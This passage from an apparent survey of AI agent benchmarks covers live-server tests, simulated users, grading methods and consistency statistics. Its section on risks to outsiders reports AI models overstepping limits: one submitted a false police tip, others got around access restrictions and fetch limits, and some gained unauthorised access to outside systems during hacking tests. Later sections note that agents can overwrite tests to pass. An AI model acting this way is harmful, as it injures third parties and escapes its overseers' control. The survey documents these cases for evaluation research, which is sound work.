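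*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 101 tasks on live servers and handles changing data more directly. Each task comes with a human-checked plan of the tool calls that lead to a correct answer. During the test, a reference agent follows this plan while the agent under test works on its own. Both get their data at about the same time, and a model judge compares their results. If the task is to find today's cheapest flight, the reference agent finds today's price, so the task's author doesn't have to write down an answer that will soon be out of date.

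With this method, a server can still fail for one agent and not the other, and someone has to repair the plan if a tool disappears. The method also suits lookups better than actions. If both agents tried to book the last room in a hotel, the second would find the hotel full.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on tasks that require an agent to change data. Its 127 tasks cover files, databases, web browsing, GitHub and Notion (notes and documents). Each task starts from a prepared state, such as a particular set of Notion pages, and a program checks afterwards whether the agent made the right changes. Tasks can require an agent to delete or rewrite material because the harness can restore it for the next attempt.

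However, MCPMark also uses GitHub and Notion, which are not local. Their owners can change how the services work, even if the test always starts with the same pages.

GPT-5 led both LiveMCP-101 and MCPMark in 2025, scoring 58.4% and 52.6% respectively. These similar scores don't mean the tests are equally hard, since LiveMCP-101 consists mainly of lookups and MCPMark of changes. MCP-Atlas results from 2026 suggest that models have improved a good deal since then. MCPMark's approach is safer for comparisons over several years, because a change in the score is more likely to come from the agent than from the data.

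### Risks to people outside the test

Live access also creates risks for people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
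- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of these cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and described the effects as minimal. In one test, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a police department's online form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

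The tip went to the real site, so police received a false report. In a local copy, it would only have added an unwanted database row, which the next reset would have deleted. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations and plans to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

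A test can also reach the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases and missed the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Telling a model that its environment is offline is therefore no substitute for blocking the connection.

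The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

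Both sets of hacking tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models, so the rate of nine in 43 is weak evidence of how often an agent would cause harm while booking a hotel. The police form case is closer to ordinary agent work because it involved only a form that anyone could fill in and a gap in the instructions.

### Simulated users in tau-bench

Customer-service tasks need a simulated customer as well as a replacement for the booking software. *tau-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the customer-service company Sierra, was an influential early benchmark that included one. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a local database, while the simulated user gets a description of who they are and what they want. Neither sees the other's instructions.

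In one airline task, the hidden description covers a flight from New York to Seattle on May 20. The user wants to leave no earlier than 11 a.m., fly economy, take three bags and pay as little as possible. They would like to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, they want to use the larger one and put the rest on a particular credit card. The description also includes an instruction to reveal only what the agent asks about.

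The policy allows only one certificate per booking and requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database. A good conversation could go like this:

1. The user asks for a flight to Seattle.
2. The agent asks for the date and the user's account number, looks up the account and searches for flights.
3. The user chooses the cheapest suitable flight and asks to pay with both certificates.
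4. The agent explains that the airline accepts only one, and the user chooses the larger one and the card.
5. The agent works out the total, including any charge for bags, lists the details and asks for confirmation.
6. The user says yes, and the agent makes the booking.

The simulated user then sends a marker that ends the conversation, and a program compares the database with the expected result. The hidden description makes this possible. The user's wording can vary from one attempt to the next, but each version should lead to the same flight, payment and number of bags. (The grading has a flaw, since an agent that does nothing passes tasks that require no change.)

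This is also a composed task, and one of its steps depends on information from the user. The agent can't calculate the card payment until it knows which certificate the user prefers, and the user has no reason to state a preference until the agent applies the policy. An agent that never asks may choose the wrong certificate even if every tool call is valid.

In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o completed about 35% of the airline tasks. ThinkingBox-Bench later used the same basic design for five kinds of business. Li and colleagues tested 18 models in 2026, and the best, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its attempts.

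### Keeping the user in character

A language model that plays a customer may reveal the whole task description in its first message, make up an order number when asked for one, or start doing the agent's job. Li and colleagues try to prevent this with a fixed set of rules for GPT-5.4-mini, which plays every user in ThinkingBox. The model may use only facts from the task description or the conversation, and it has to copy names, dates and numbers exactly. It should answer only the current question. If it can't answer any part of a request, it should say it doesn't know. If the agent asks it to write or look up something, it should tell the agent to do it.

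Before each reply, the simulated user gets the description and the visible conversation, including the agent's latest message. It doesn't see the agent's tool calls or their results. If the agent claims that a failed refund succeeded, the simulated user can't tell that the claim is false, and a real customer might not be able to either.

The simulated user's replies still vary, so the conversations differ across 20 attempts at one task. An agent that passes all 20 has coped with some variation in the user's wording as well as in its own decisions. However, a tester can't tell from the score alone whether a failure came from the agent's decisions or from an unusual reply by the simulated user.

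### Users who can act

In tau-bench and ThinkingBox, the user can only talk. But when a technician helps someone over the phone, only the customer can press the buttons. *tau²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds telephone-support tasks of this kind to the shop and airline tasks. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, while the simulated user has separate tools to check a simulated phone's signal, restart the phone or turn a setting on and off.

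Suppose a customer is abroad and has no mobile data. Roaming may be off in the customer's account, on the phone or in both places. The agent can check and correct the account, but for the phone it has to ask the customer to check the settings, interpret the answer and explain what to change. If roaming is off in both places, correcting the account alone won't restore the connection, so the agent and the customer both have to make tool calls. Some of the agent's decisions also depend on results that only the customer can see.

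Barres and colleagues measured how much this cooperation adds to the difficulty by running the same telephone tasks without a user, so that the agent also controlled the phone. The success rates of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were roughly 20 percentage points lower when they had to work through a user. The problems and solutions were the same in both versions, so the difference came from communicating with the user or from the user's own mistakes.

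Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty, at least with a cooperative user. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telephone tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1 earlier that year. A score this high leaves little room to distinguish between the models of late 2026. It also suggests that simulated users can follow technical instructions reliably enough for an agent to solve nearly every task.

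### How often simulated users make mistakes

A mistake by the simulated user can turn a good attempt into a failure. In the hotel example, an agent might ask whether a manager has approved the change. If the user wrongly says yes and the agent has no record to check, the agent may change the room and fail the task.

Li and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 19,390 messages that the simulated user wrote in 9,157 conversations, not counting the fixed opening messages. They called a message ungrounded if it contradicted the available information or made an unsupported claim that could affect the task, for example about someone's identity, an approval or an amount of money. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 labelled each message separately. When their labels differed, the two models debated the case for up to five rounds.

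The two models classified 1,227 messages, or 6.33%, as ungrounded, left 57 unresolved and accepted the rest. Two people then checked a sample of 120 messages without seeing the models' labels. Both agreed with the models on all 60 accepted messages, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 ungrounded labels and the other only 30.

If about half of the 1,227 labels are right, the error rate is closer to 3% than to 6%. But a sample of 60 accepted messages is too small to rule out missed errors. Even if the models had missed an error in 6% of the messages they accepted, the reviewers could plausibly have drawn 60 good ones, and the true rate could then be as high as about 9%. The audit also accepts a false claim when the user repeats it, because by then the claim is part of the conversation. It therefore counts an error when it first appears but doesn't measure how long it persists.

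The errors were not spread evenly among the agents, although the simulated user was always the same model:

| Agent | User messages checked | Labelled ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,539 | 0.39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 527 | 1.71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512 | 10.35% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 1,635 | 19.20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,269 | 23.88% |

An agent's questions may affect how often the simulated user makes something up. A request for five details, three of which the user doesn't have, gives it more opportunity to invent answers than a request for an email address. Whatever the cause, the errors can't be treated as random noise that affects all models equally. People did not check the labels separately for each agent, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap between 0.39% and 23.88% is unlikely to come from labelling errors alone. The audit examined only what the user said, not how many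 attempts failed because of the errors.

Barres and colleagues counted errors by conversation instead. In tau²-bench, the simulated user made at least one error in about 40% of shop conversations, 47% of airline conversations and 16% of telephone conversations. Most errors were harmless. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 12% of shop, 13% of airline and 6% of telephone conversations. The telephone user can check the simulated phone instead of relying on a written description, so it has less to invent. In ThinkingBox, 9.8% of conversations contained at least one message labelled ungrounded. The two studies define errors differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove that ThinkingBox's simulated user is better.

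A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a person. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real people on tau-bench's shop tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with real people, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. A gap of a few points between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better unless both were tested with the same simulated user. Even then, their ranking might be different with real customers.

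### Users who never change their minds

ThinkingBox's users are unusually easy to deal with. Their instructions are to stay patient, keep the same goal and repeat information whenever the agent asks. An agent that forgets an email address can therefore ask for it three times with little penalty, while a real customer might give up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test agents with users who misremember details, change their goals or stop cooperating.

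Each of these would require something different from the hotel agent. If the traveller gives the wrong arrival date, the agent should notice that it doesn't match the booking and ask about it. If the traveller says the manager has already agreed, the agent still has to look for the approval. A traveller who learns that approval will take two days may decide to keep the suite after all. The agent then has to drop the change and withdraw any request it has already sent to the manager, which it may do badly even if it is good at carrying out a fixed plan.

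Benchmark designers keep the user's goal fixed mainly because they need to know what the database should look like at the end. They could still include many changes of mind by writing them into the user's hidden description. For example, the user could ask for a deluxe room, wait until the agent explains the approval rule, and then cancel the request. The correct result would be the original booking with no open request for approval, which a program could check as usual. Real users, such as visitors to Arena's Agent Mode, change their minds without a script, so nobody can prepare the correct final records in advance.

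## How a benchmark decides that a task was done

A grader can mistakenly pass an attempt that didn't do the task (a *false pass*) or fail one that did (a *false fail*). Which mistake it tends to make depends largely on whether it examines the agent's calls, the agent's reply or the records the agent leaves behind.

Microsoft's quiet-room task is useful for comparing the methods. A traveller asks for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a related support ticket is open. According to Microsoft, a correct attempt requires the agent to add the preference to the booking, mark the ticket as solved with the right resolution, and tell the traveller that the room depends on availability.

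### Matching a reference trajectory

One way to grade this task is to compare the agent's calls with a solution that someone wrote in advance. Microsoft prints such a test as an example of what to avoid. It requires exactly these four calls, in this order:

```
get_booking → get_customer_profile → modify_booking → update_ticket
```

The test rejects valid routes, such as opening the support ticket first. It can also pass bad work, because it compares only the names of the calls. An agent that wrote "late checkout" into the booking instead of "quiet room" would make the same four calls and pass. A stricter version could also compare the arguments, as BFCL does for single calls, but then a harmless difference in any argument could fail a good attempt.

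A grader that requires the reference sequence can reject many correct attempts. On NESTful, the benchmark of nested calls, Qwen3-8B solved 34.5% of the tasks but matched the reference sequence in only 24.6%. It therefore solved at least 9.9% of the tasks with a different sequence. Such a grader would have failed those attempts, which make up more than a quarter of the tasks the model solved.

For each task in MCP-Atlas, an expert carried out a correct solution on the actual servers, which showed that the task was possible. Bandi and colleagues also use these reference trajectories to work out why an agent failed, but never to decide whether it passed.

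### Required and forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark with 1,032 test cases and 34 tools, replaces the full sequence with a list of key events. *Milestones* are events that must happen during an attempt, and *minefields* are events that must not.

In one example, the agent has to send a message to someone. It must first search the contacts with the right arguments and meet one other condition, such as having a working mobile connection, in either order. The milestones form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows show what has to come first and never form a loop. The agent may make any number of other calls along the way.

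For the $1,450 suite, one milestone could be looking up the booking, and a minefield could be changing the room before finding a manager's approval. This minefield would catch all 15 attempts in which Qwen3.8-27B changed the room, whatever else the agent did first. It would also catch an agent that changed the room and then changed it back.

Milestones also show how far a failed attempt got. *ToolSandbox* scores how closely a trajectory matches the milestones, so an agent that found the right contact but never sent the message can score higher than one that did neither.

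False passes happen when an agent does something that the task's author didn't foresee. For example, an agent that leaves the suite alone but cancels another guest's booking will pass unless the author thought to forbid that. Milestones that are too specific cause false fails. If the user mentions the recipient's phone number in the conversation, the agent has no reason to search the contacts, but it will miss a milestone that requires the search.

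### Matching the final answer

When the user only wants information, the grader can ignore the tool calls and compare the agent's answer with the correct one. The answer to GAIA's question about the acne trial is 90. A grader that compares whole strings would reject "90 participants" unless it first removed the extra word. A grader that only searches the reply for "90" would accept "90 participants", but it would also accept "the number is not 90" or a list of ten guesses that includes 90.

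Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders of this kind accept equivalent wording, recognise negation and reject replies that list every possible answer. They also recommend answers that are hard to guess. In WebArena, they found that a reply could pass if it contained the correct phrase, even among irrelevant material. For impossible tasks, whose correct answer is "N/A", the model judge accepted an empty reply. These problems made WebArena scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high.

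For 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, tau-bench counts an answer as correct if it contains a certain piece of text from the database. An agent that copies the entire database into its reply passes all of these tasks.

Hidden assumptions about format can instead make scores too low. A grader that requires the line to begin with "Answer:" can mark a correct reply wrong if the instructions don't mention this. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which such assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. They count a failure to follow a stated format as a real failure.

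### Scoring separate claims

A long answer can be partly right, and two good answers may share hardly any wording. MCP-Atlas therefore divides the correct answer into *claims*, separate statements of fact that the agent's reply should contain. A model judge gives each claim 1 point if the reply fulfils it, 0.5 if it does so partially and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* claims and scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the result is

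coverage = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ*) / *n*

and the agent passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

For example, suppose a company has offices in Lisbon and Oslo. A user asks how much rain each city had yesterday, which had more, and how far apart the offices are. The task's author lists four claims: Lisbon had 4 mm, Oslo had 11 mm, Oslo had more, and the offices are about 2,740 km apart. This is how four different replies would score:

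| Reply | Lisbon | Oslo | Which had more | Distance | Coverage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the distance only as "over 2,000 km" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | Pass |
| Leaves out the distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Gives both amounts correctly but concludes that Lisbon had more | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Gives Oslo 3 mm and concludes that Lisbon had more | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Fail |

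The third reply passes even though it wrongly answers what may have been the user's main question. All claims count equally, so that mistake counts the same as a missing distance.

In a task with *n* claims, an agent can lose up to *n*/4 points and still pass. If there is only one claim, the agent has to fulfil it completely. With four claims it can miss one, and with 23, the most in any MCP-Atlas task, it can miss five. The average task has 4.7 claims, so most tasks probably allow at most one missed claim.

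Bandi and colleagues chose claims over a single overall rating because a judge that rates a whole reply may favour a long one over a short one that is equally correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each graded every attempt, and the main results use Gemini's grades. Claims narrow the judge's job, but the choice of judge still moved a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to 21 to 46 of the 1,000 tasks. The judges may have disagreed about more tasks than that, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the total. All three judges were also among the 20 models tested, so any preference for their own answers could affect the ranking.

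This kind of grader checks only the final reply. If the agent deletes a file while looking up the rainfall, its score stays the same. The servers are live, so a correct answer could fail if the data has changed since an expert wrote the claims.

### Comparing the final state

Tasks that change something need a grader that examines the records. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, tests the apps' final state. Li and colleagues point out that these tests accept different solutions and detect unwanted changes.

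A test that checks only for the requested change can miss unwanted ones. Suppose an agent has to delete one appointment and empties the whole calendar. The appointment is gone, so the attempt passes. A test that also compared the rest of the calendar with its starting state would fail the attempt because the other appointments are missing.

ThinkingBox meets both needs with one comparison. For each task, Li and colleagues prepare a *golden state*, a database as a correct attempt would leave it. After the attempt, the test program calculates a *hash* of the golden state and of the agent's database. A hash is a short code that in practice differs whenever the data differ. If the two codes match, the agent made every required change and no others. If they don't, the program lists the fields that differ.

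Of the 79,853 failed attempts that Li and colleagues analysed, 98.95% left a database that didn't match the expected one. A field had the wrong value in 77.61% of the failures, an unwanted change or record was present in 43.30%, and a required one was missing in 25.36%. One attempt can contain several of these errors. Checking only for the requested changes would have missed many of the unwanted ones.

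Checking the database can't show whether an agent met some requirements, such as giving the warning about availability in the quiet-room task. In another type of hotel task, the agent must not reveal how the company privately classifies a hotel. For the 30 ThinkingBox tasks with such requirements, half of them for the hotel and half for a bank's internal IT desk, a model judge also answers yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues didn't use the judge on all 507 tasks because its variability would then affect every verdict.

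An attempt passes only if it passes every check. Li and colleagues write this as

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₘ*

where *m* is the number of checks and each *c* is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A single zero makes the whole product zero. In the quiet-room task, *c*₁ is 1 if the databases match and *c*₂ is 1 if the reply mentions availability. An agent that updates every record correctly but promises the traveller a quiet room gets *V* = 1 × 0 = 0.

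For the $1,450 suite, a single comparison covers the whole database, but the calculation is easier to follow if we split it into three conditions: the booking is unchanged (*c*₁), the payments are unchanged (*c*₂), and everything else, including the support ticket, is as expected (*c*₃).

| Result of the attempt | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₃ | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the room, refunded money and marked the ticket as solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
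| The agent left the booking and payments alone but missed a tag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All records are as expected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before its further training, Qwen3.8-27B had 15 attempts like the first row. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that the trained model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts, but that one attempt lacked an expected tag. That attempt failed, so the trained model's pass rate on this task was 95%.

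Multiplying the checks is stricter than averaging them. Suppose a fourth condition required the customer's own record to be unchanged, and an agent met every condition except that it refunded money without approval. Its average would be 0.75, enough to pass under MCP-Atlas's rule, but *V* would be 0. An average makes sense for a report in which one missing fact does little harm, but meeting the other three conditions here doesn't make up for an unauthorised refund.

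The drawback is that a missing tag counts as much as a wrong refund, so a ThinkingBox score measures how often an agent gets everything right, but not how much harm its failures would do.

A final-state grader can enforce a policy without reading the conversation. In one insurance task, a customer wants more time to pay $210. She has already had two payment arrangements in 12 months, the most the policy allows for her type of account. One agent looked this up, granted a third anyway and truthfully reported all of it. Every call ran without an error, but the attempt failed because the correct database contains no third arrangement.

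The same strictness can fail an attempt that looks finished. In one shop task, a customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and reported that it was still open, and the simulated user replied that this solved the problem. The attempt failed because the agent had not put the ticket on hold, as the shop's policy requires while the carrier investigates. The verdict is fair because the agent had access to the policy, but someone who read only the conversation could easily disagree.

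A benchmark can wrongly fail an agent when a task has more than one good ending. Each ThinkingBox task has a single golden state, so Li and colleagues left out cases with several defensible outcomes. This makes the verdicts more reliable but removes a kind of decision that office workers often have to make.

The wording of a field can affect whether an agent passes. In Microsoft's simplified test for the quiet room, the booking must contain "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". Li and colleagues print an attempt at the same booking in which GPT-5.4 entered only "quiet room" and passed, so the real test evidently differs from the simplified one. A strict comparison with either phrase would fail an agent that entered the other, though a hotel clerk might treat the two much the same.

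### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues investigated how common such errors were. They studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and errors other researchers had reported, and wrote the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks, including GAIA, WebArena, OSWorld and tau-bench.

The checklist is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent really did the task. When both hold, they form a chain:

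the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent does the task ⇔ the grader reports a pass

Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity, so at least four had both. All ten also had shortcomings in the reporting of results, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

These counts don't show how wrong the scores were. The effects of the individual faults varied a great deal:

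| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Loose answer matching and an untested model judge | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Correctness about 31 percentage points too high |
| OSWorld | Changes to live websites break the checks | One agent's score in the Chrome section up to 28 points too low |
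| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% is possible without doing any task |
| tau-bench (airline) | Some tasks require no change to the database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |

On tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o. In 19 of the 50 tasks (38%), the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that sends empty replies passes all 19, while the GPT-4o agent scored 35% overall. If the do-nothing agent could also copy out the database, it would score 40%.

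GPT-4o's 35% corresponds to 17 or 18 tasks, so it must have failed at least one of the 19 that the idle agent passed, presumably by making a change that the policy forbids. These tasks are therefore useful for testing whether an agent can refuse a request it has the tools to carry out, as the suite task does. However, an agent that does nothing also passes them, so a pass doesn't show that the agent looked up the ticket, applied the rule and refused.

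Whether this fault lies in the task or the grader depends on what the task requires. If the agent only has to leave the ticket alone, the idle agent completed the task, and the problem is that doing so took no ability. If the agent also has to explain the refusal to the customer, the idle agent didn't complete the task, and the grader should have failed it.

To guard against this fault, ThinkingBox-Bench reviewers accept a task only after confirming that an agent that does nothing fails it, even when the right response is to refuse the customer's request. A support agent who turns down a request usually still has to record it, so the correct final database differs from the initial one. In the suite task, the expected tag is part of that record.

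Another remedy, which requires no new tasks, is to publish the scores of simple baselines next to those of real agents, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. If an agent that does nothing gets 38%, a score of 45% is much less impressive than it looks. Separate scores for tasks that do and don't require a change would be even more informative, because an agent that acts too readily can get the same total as one that refuses too readily.

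Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web software. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers hidden data from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`. But a command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in a query. This one fault made scores 32.5% too high. Altogether, applying the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, which security experts confirmed.

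### Grading the result or the route

Graders that compare answers, claims or final records check the result of an attempt, while those that match trajectories or events check at least some of the steps that led to it. Checking results has a clear advantage in a benchmark that people will use for years, because newer models may find solutions that the task's author never thought of, and the grader can accept them without revision.

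However, an agent can get a good result by luck. Suppose that a manager has approved the traveller's move to a deluxe room. An agent that changes the room without looking for the approval leaves the same records as one that finds it first, so a final-state grader passes both.

Test authors can catch the careless agent without examining its steps by adding a second version of the task in which no approval exists. The careless agent passes the first version and fails the second, so it scores 50% on the pair, while the careful agent can score 100%. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the agent's calls, so their benchmark can reveal this kind of carelessness only through differences between tasks.

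An agent can break a rule without changing the database, in which case the violation shows up only in the trajectory. For example, an agent that opens another customer's file out of confusion leaves the database unchanged, but in a real company this could be a breach of privacy.

Other violations disappear because the agent reverses them, as when an agent in BFCL deletes a file and then recreates it. The comparison can catch some of these cases if the database also records changes. ThinkingBox's bookings, for example, contain a modification history, so changing a room and then changing it back should still leave an entry.

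Judging the steps an agent took also has drawbacks, as the NESTful results show. A program can easily check for specific calls, but a person or a model has to read the whole trajectory to judge anything subtler. In ThinkingBox, an attempt averages between 24 and 45 messages, depending on the model. A model judge that read every attempt would add its own errors to the scores.

Forbidden events are generally safer to check than required ones. The rule "Do not change the room before finding an approval" applies to every valid route, but "Call the approvals tool" doesn't, because the agent might find the same approval in an earlier support ticket. The best general-purpose grader therefore probably compares the final state and checks for a short list of forbidden events.

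Li and colleagues' formula already allows for this, because a check can use the trajectory as well as the final records. For the version with an approval, a tester could add a check that is 1 if the agent saw the approval before changing the room and 0 otherwise. The careless agent would then fail both versions.

How much the steps an agent takes matter also depends on who uses the score. A researcher testing whether a model can find an obscure fact may not care which websites it visited. A company that plans to let an agent issue refunds has to care whether the agent checked the customer's identity, even if every refund in the test happened to go to the right person.

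The choice also affects what a model learns when developers train it on the grader's results, as Microsoft did with Qwen3.8-27B. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed, and Microsoft acknowledges that such a reward covers only what the checks require. If a check ignores the final message, as in most of ThinkingBox's tasks, the training doesn't directly reward the model for describing its work truthfully. Training can also reinforce a careless route that passes as much as a careful one.

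## How repeated runs become a score

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, as Qwen3.8-27B did with the $1,450 suite. Testers therefore repeat each task and combine the passes and failures into one number.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The usual score is *pass@1*, the average share of attempts that succeed. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *pass^k*, which tau-bench introduced, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

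Two imaginary agents with the same average can differ widely on the other measures:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

The last figure is 0.5²⁰. It resembles the earlier calculation for a chain of steps, but here each factor is a whole attempt.

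In practice nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task. A tester who has run the task *n* times and seen *c* successes can estimate both measures for any k up to *n*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, k) / C(*n*, k)

pass^k = C(*c*, k) / C(*n*, k)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With five attempts, three successes and *k* = 2, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. Both fail in one pair, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. The tester does this for every task and averages the results.

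Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful attempt more than once. In the example, it gives 0.6² = 36% instead of 30%.

### Twenty attempts at every ThinkingBox task

Li and colleagues ran 18 models on their 507 office tasks, with each model attempting each task 20 times. When *n* and *k* are both 20, pass@20 is simply the share of tasks that the model passed at least once, and pass^20 is the share that it passed every time.

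| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed all 20 times | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 82 | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 38 | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the two imaginary agents. Their averages differ by less than a percentage point, but Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. A company that compared only their pass@1 scores would miss this difference in consistency.

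Some published figures for pass^20 are higher than these. The paper gives 17.60% for Kimi-K3 and 10.93% for Qwen3.8-27B, while Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* counts 38 of 507 tasks for Qwen, or 7.5%. The difference comes from the shortcut. A task with 19 passes in 20 attempts counts as zero under the strict formula, but as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task, under the shortcut. Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because the strict count is zero for so many tasks that it hardly distinguishes the weaker models. However, their 47.53% for Opus 5 is the strict count, 241 of 507, so comparing it with Kimi-K3's 17.60% appears to mix two methods. With the strict count for both, Opus 5 falls from 66.5% to 47.5% and Kimi-K3 from 57.4% to 13.4%.

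Further training improved Qwen's consistency more than its average pass rate. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, while the number of tasks it passed in every run rose from 38 to 107.

### ShellBench: three attempts, five harnesses

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of repeated runs on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of emails, receipts and saved web pages. The November version covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models, and the December edition covers 84,600 by 19. Each model tried each task three times in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort.

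Over all of these, pass@1 was 42.9%, pass@3 was 59.9% and pass^3 was 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, with a pass@1 of 62.5% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. If it had the same chance of passing every task, its pass^3 would be 0.625³, or 24%, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, as they were in ThinkingBox. The two benchmarks' figures for repeated success can't be compared directly, because three passes in a row are much easier than 20.

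Grading errors also lower pass^k, and the effect grows with k. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good attempts, a perfect agent gets a pass^3 of 86% and a pass^20 of 36%. This matters for ShellBench because a model judge grades 90 of its tasks, and an attempt has to meet every criterion, typically seven or eight of them. People rechecked a sample of the judge's decisions on single criteria and confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Judge errors therefore probably cause some of the apparent inconsistency in ShellBench.

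Strict criteria can also hide partial success. In the restaurant task, the agent chose a suitable place in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent didn't name all the files it had based its choice on. Failing these attempts is defensible because the user had asked for the files, but the 26% pass rate is a poor measure of how often the agent chose a suitable restaurant.

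### How certain a score is

Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts on ThinkingBox. If these were 10,140 independent trials, its score of 66.5% would be accurate to within about 0.9 percentage points. But 20 attempts at one task tend to go the same way, so they contain less information than single attempts at 20 different tasks. Li and colleagues separate the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the score = (τ² + σ²) / *M*

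Here *M* is the number of tasks, τ² measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and σ² is the average random variation that remains in a task's observed success rate. More attempts per task reduce σ², but only more tasks reduce the contribution of τ².

On 100 tasks with 20 attempts each, the score of the imaginary agent that solves each task half the time has a *standard error*, the typical size of a chance deviation, of 1.1 percentage points. For the agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, the standard error is 5 points, and a thousand more attempts at the same tasks wouldn't reduce it, because that agent's score depends entirely on which tasks the benchmark happens to include.

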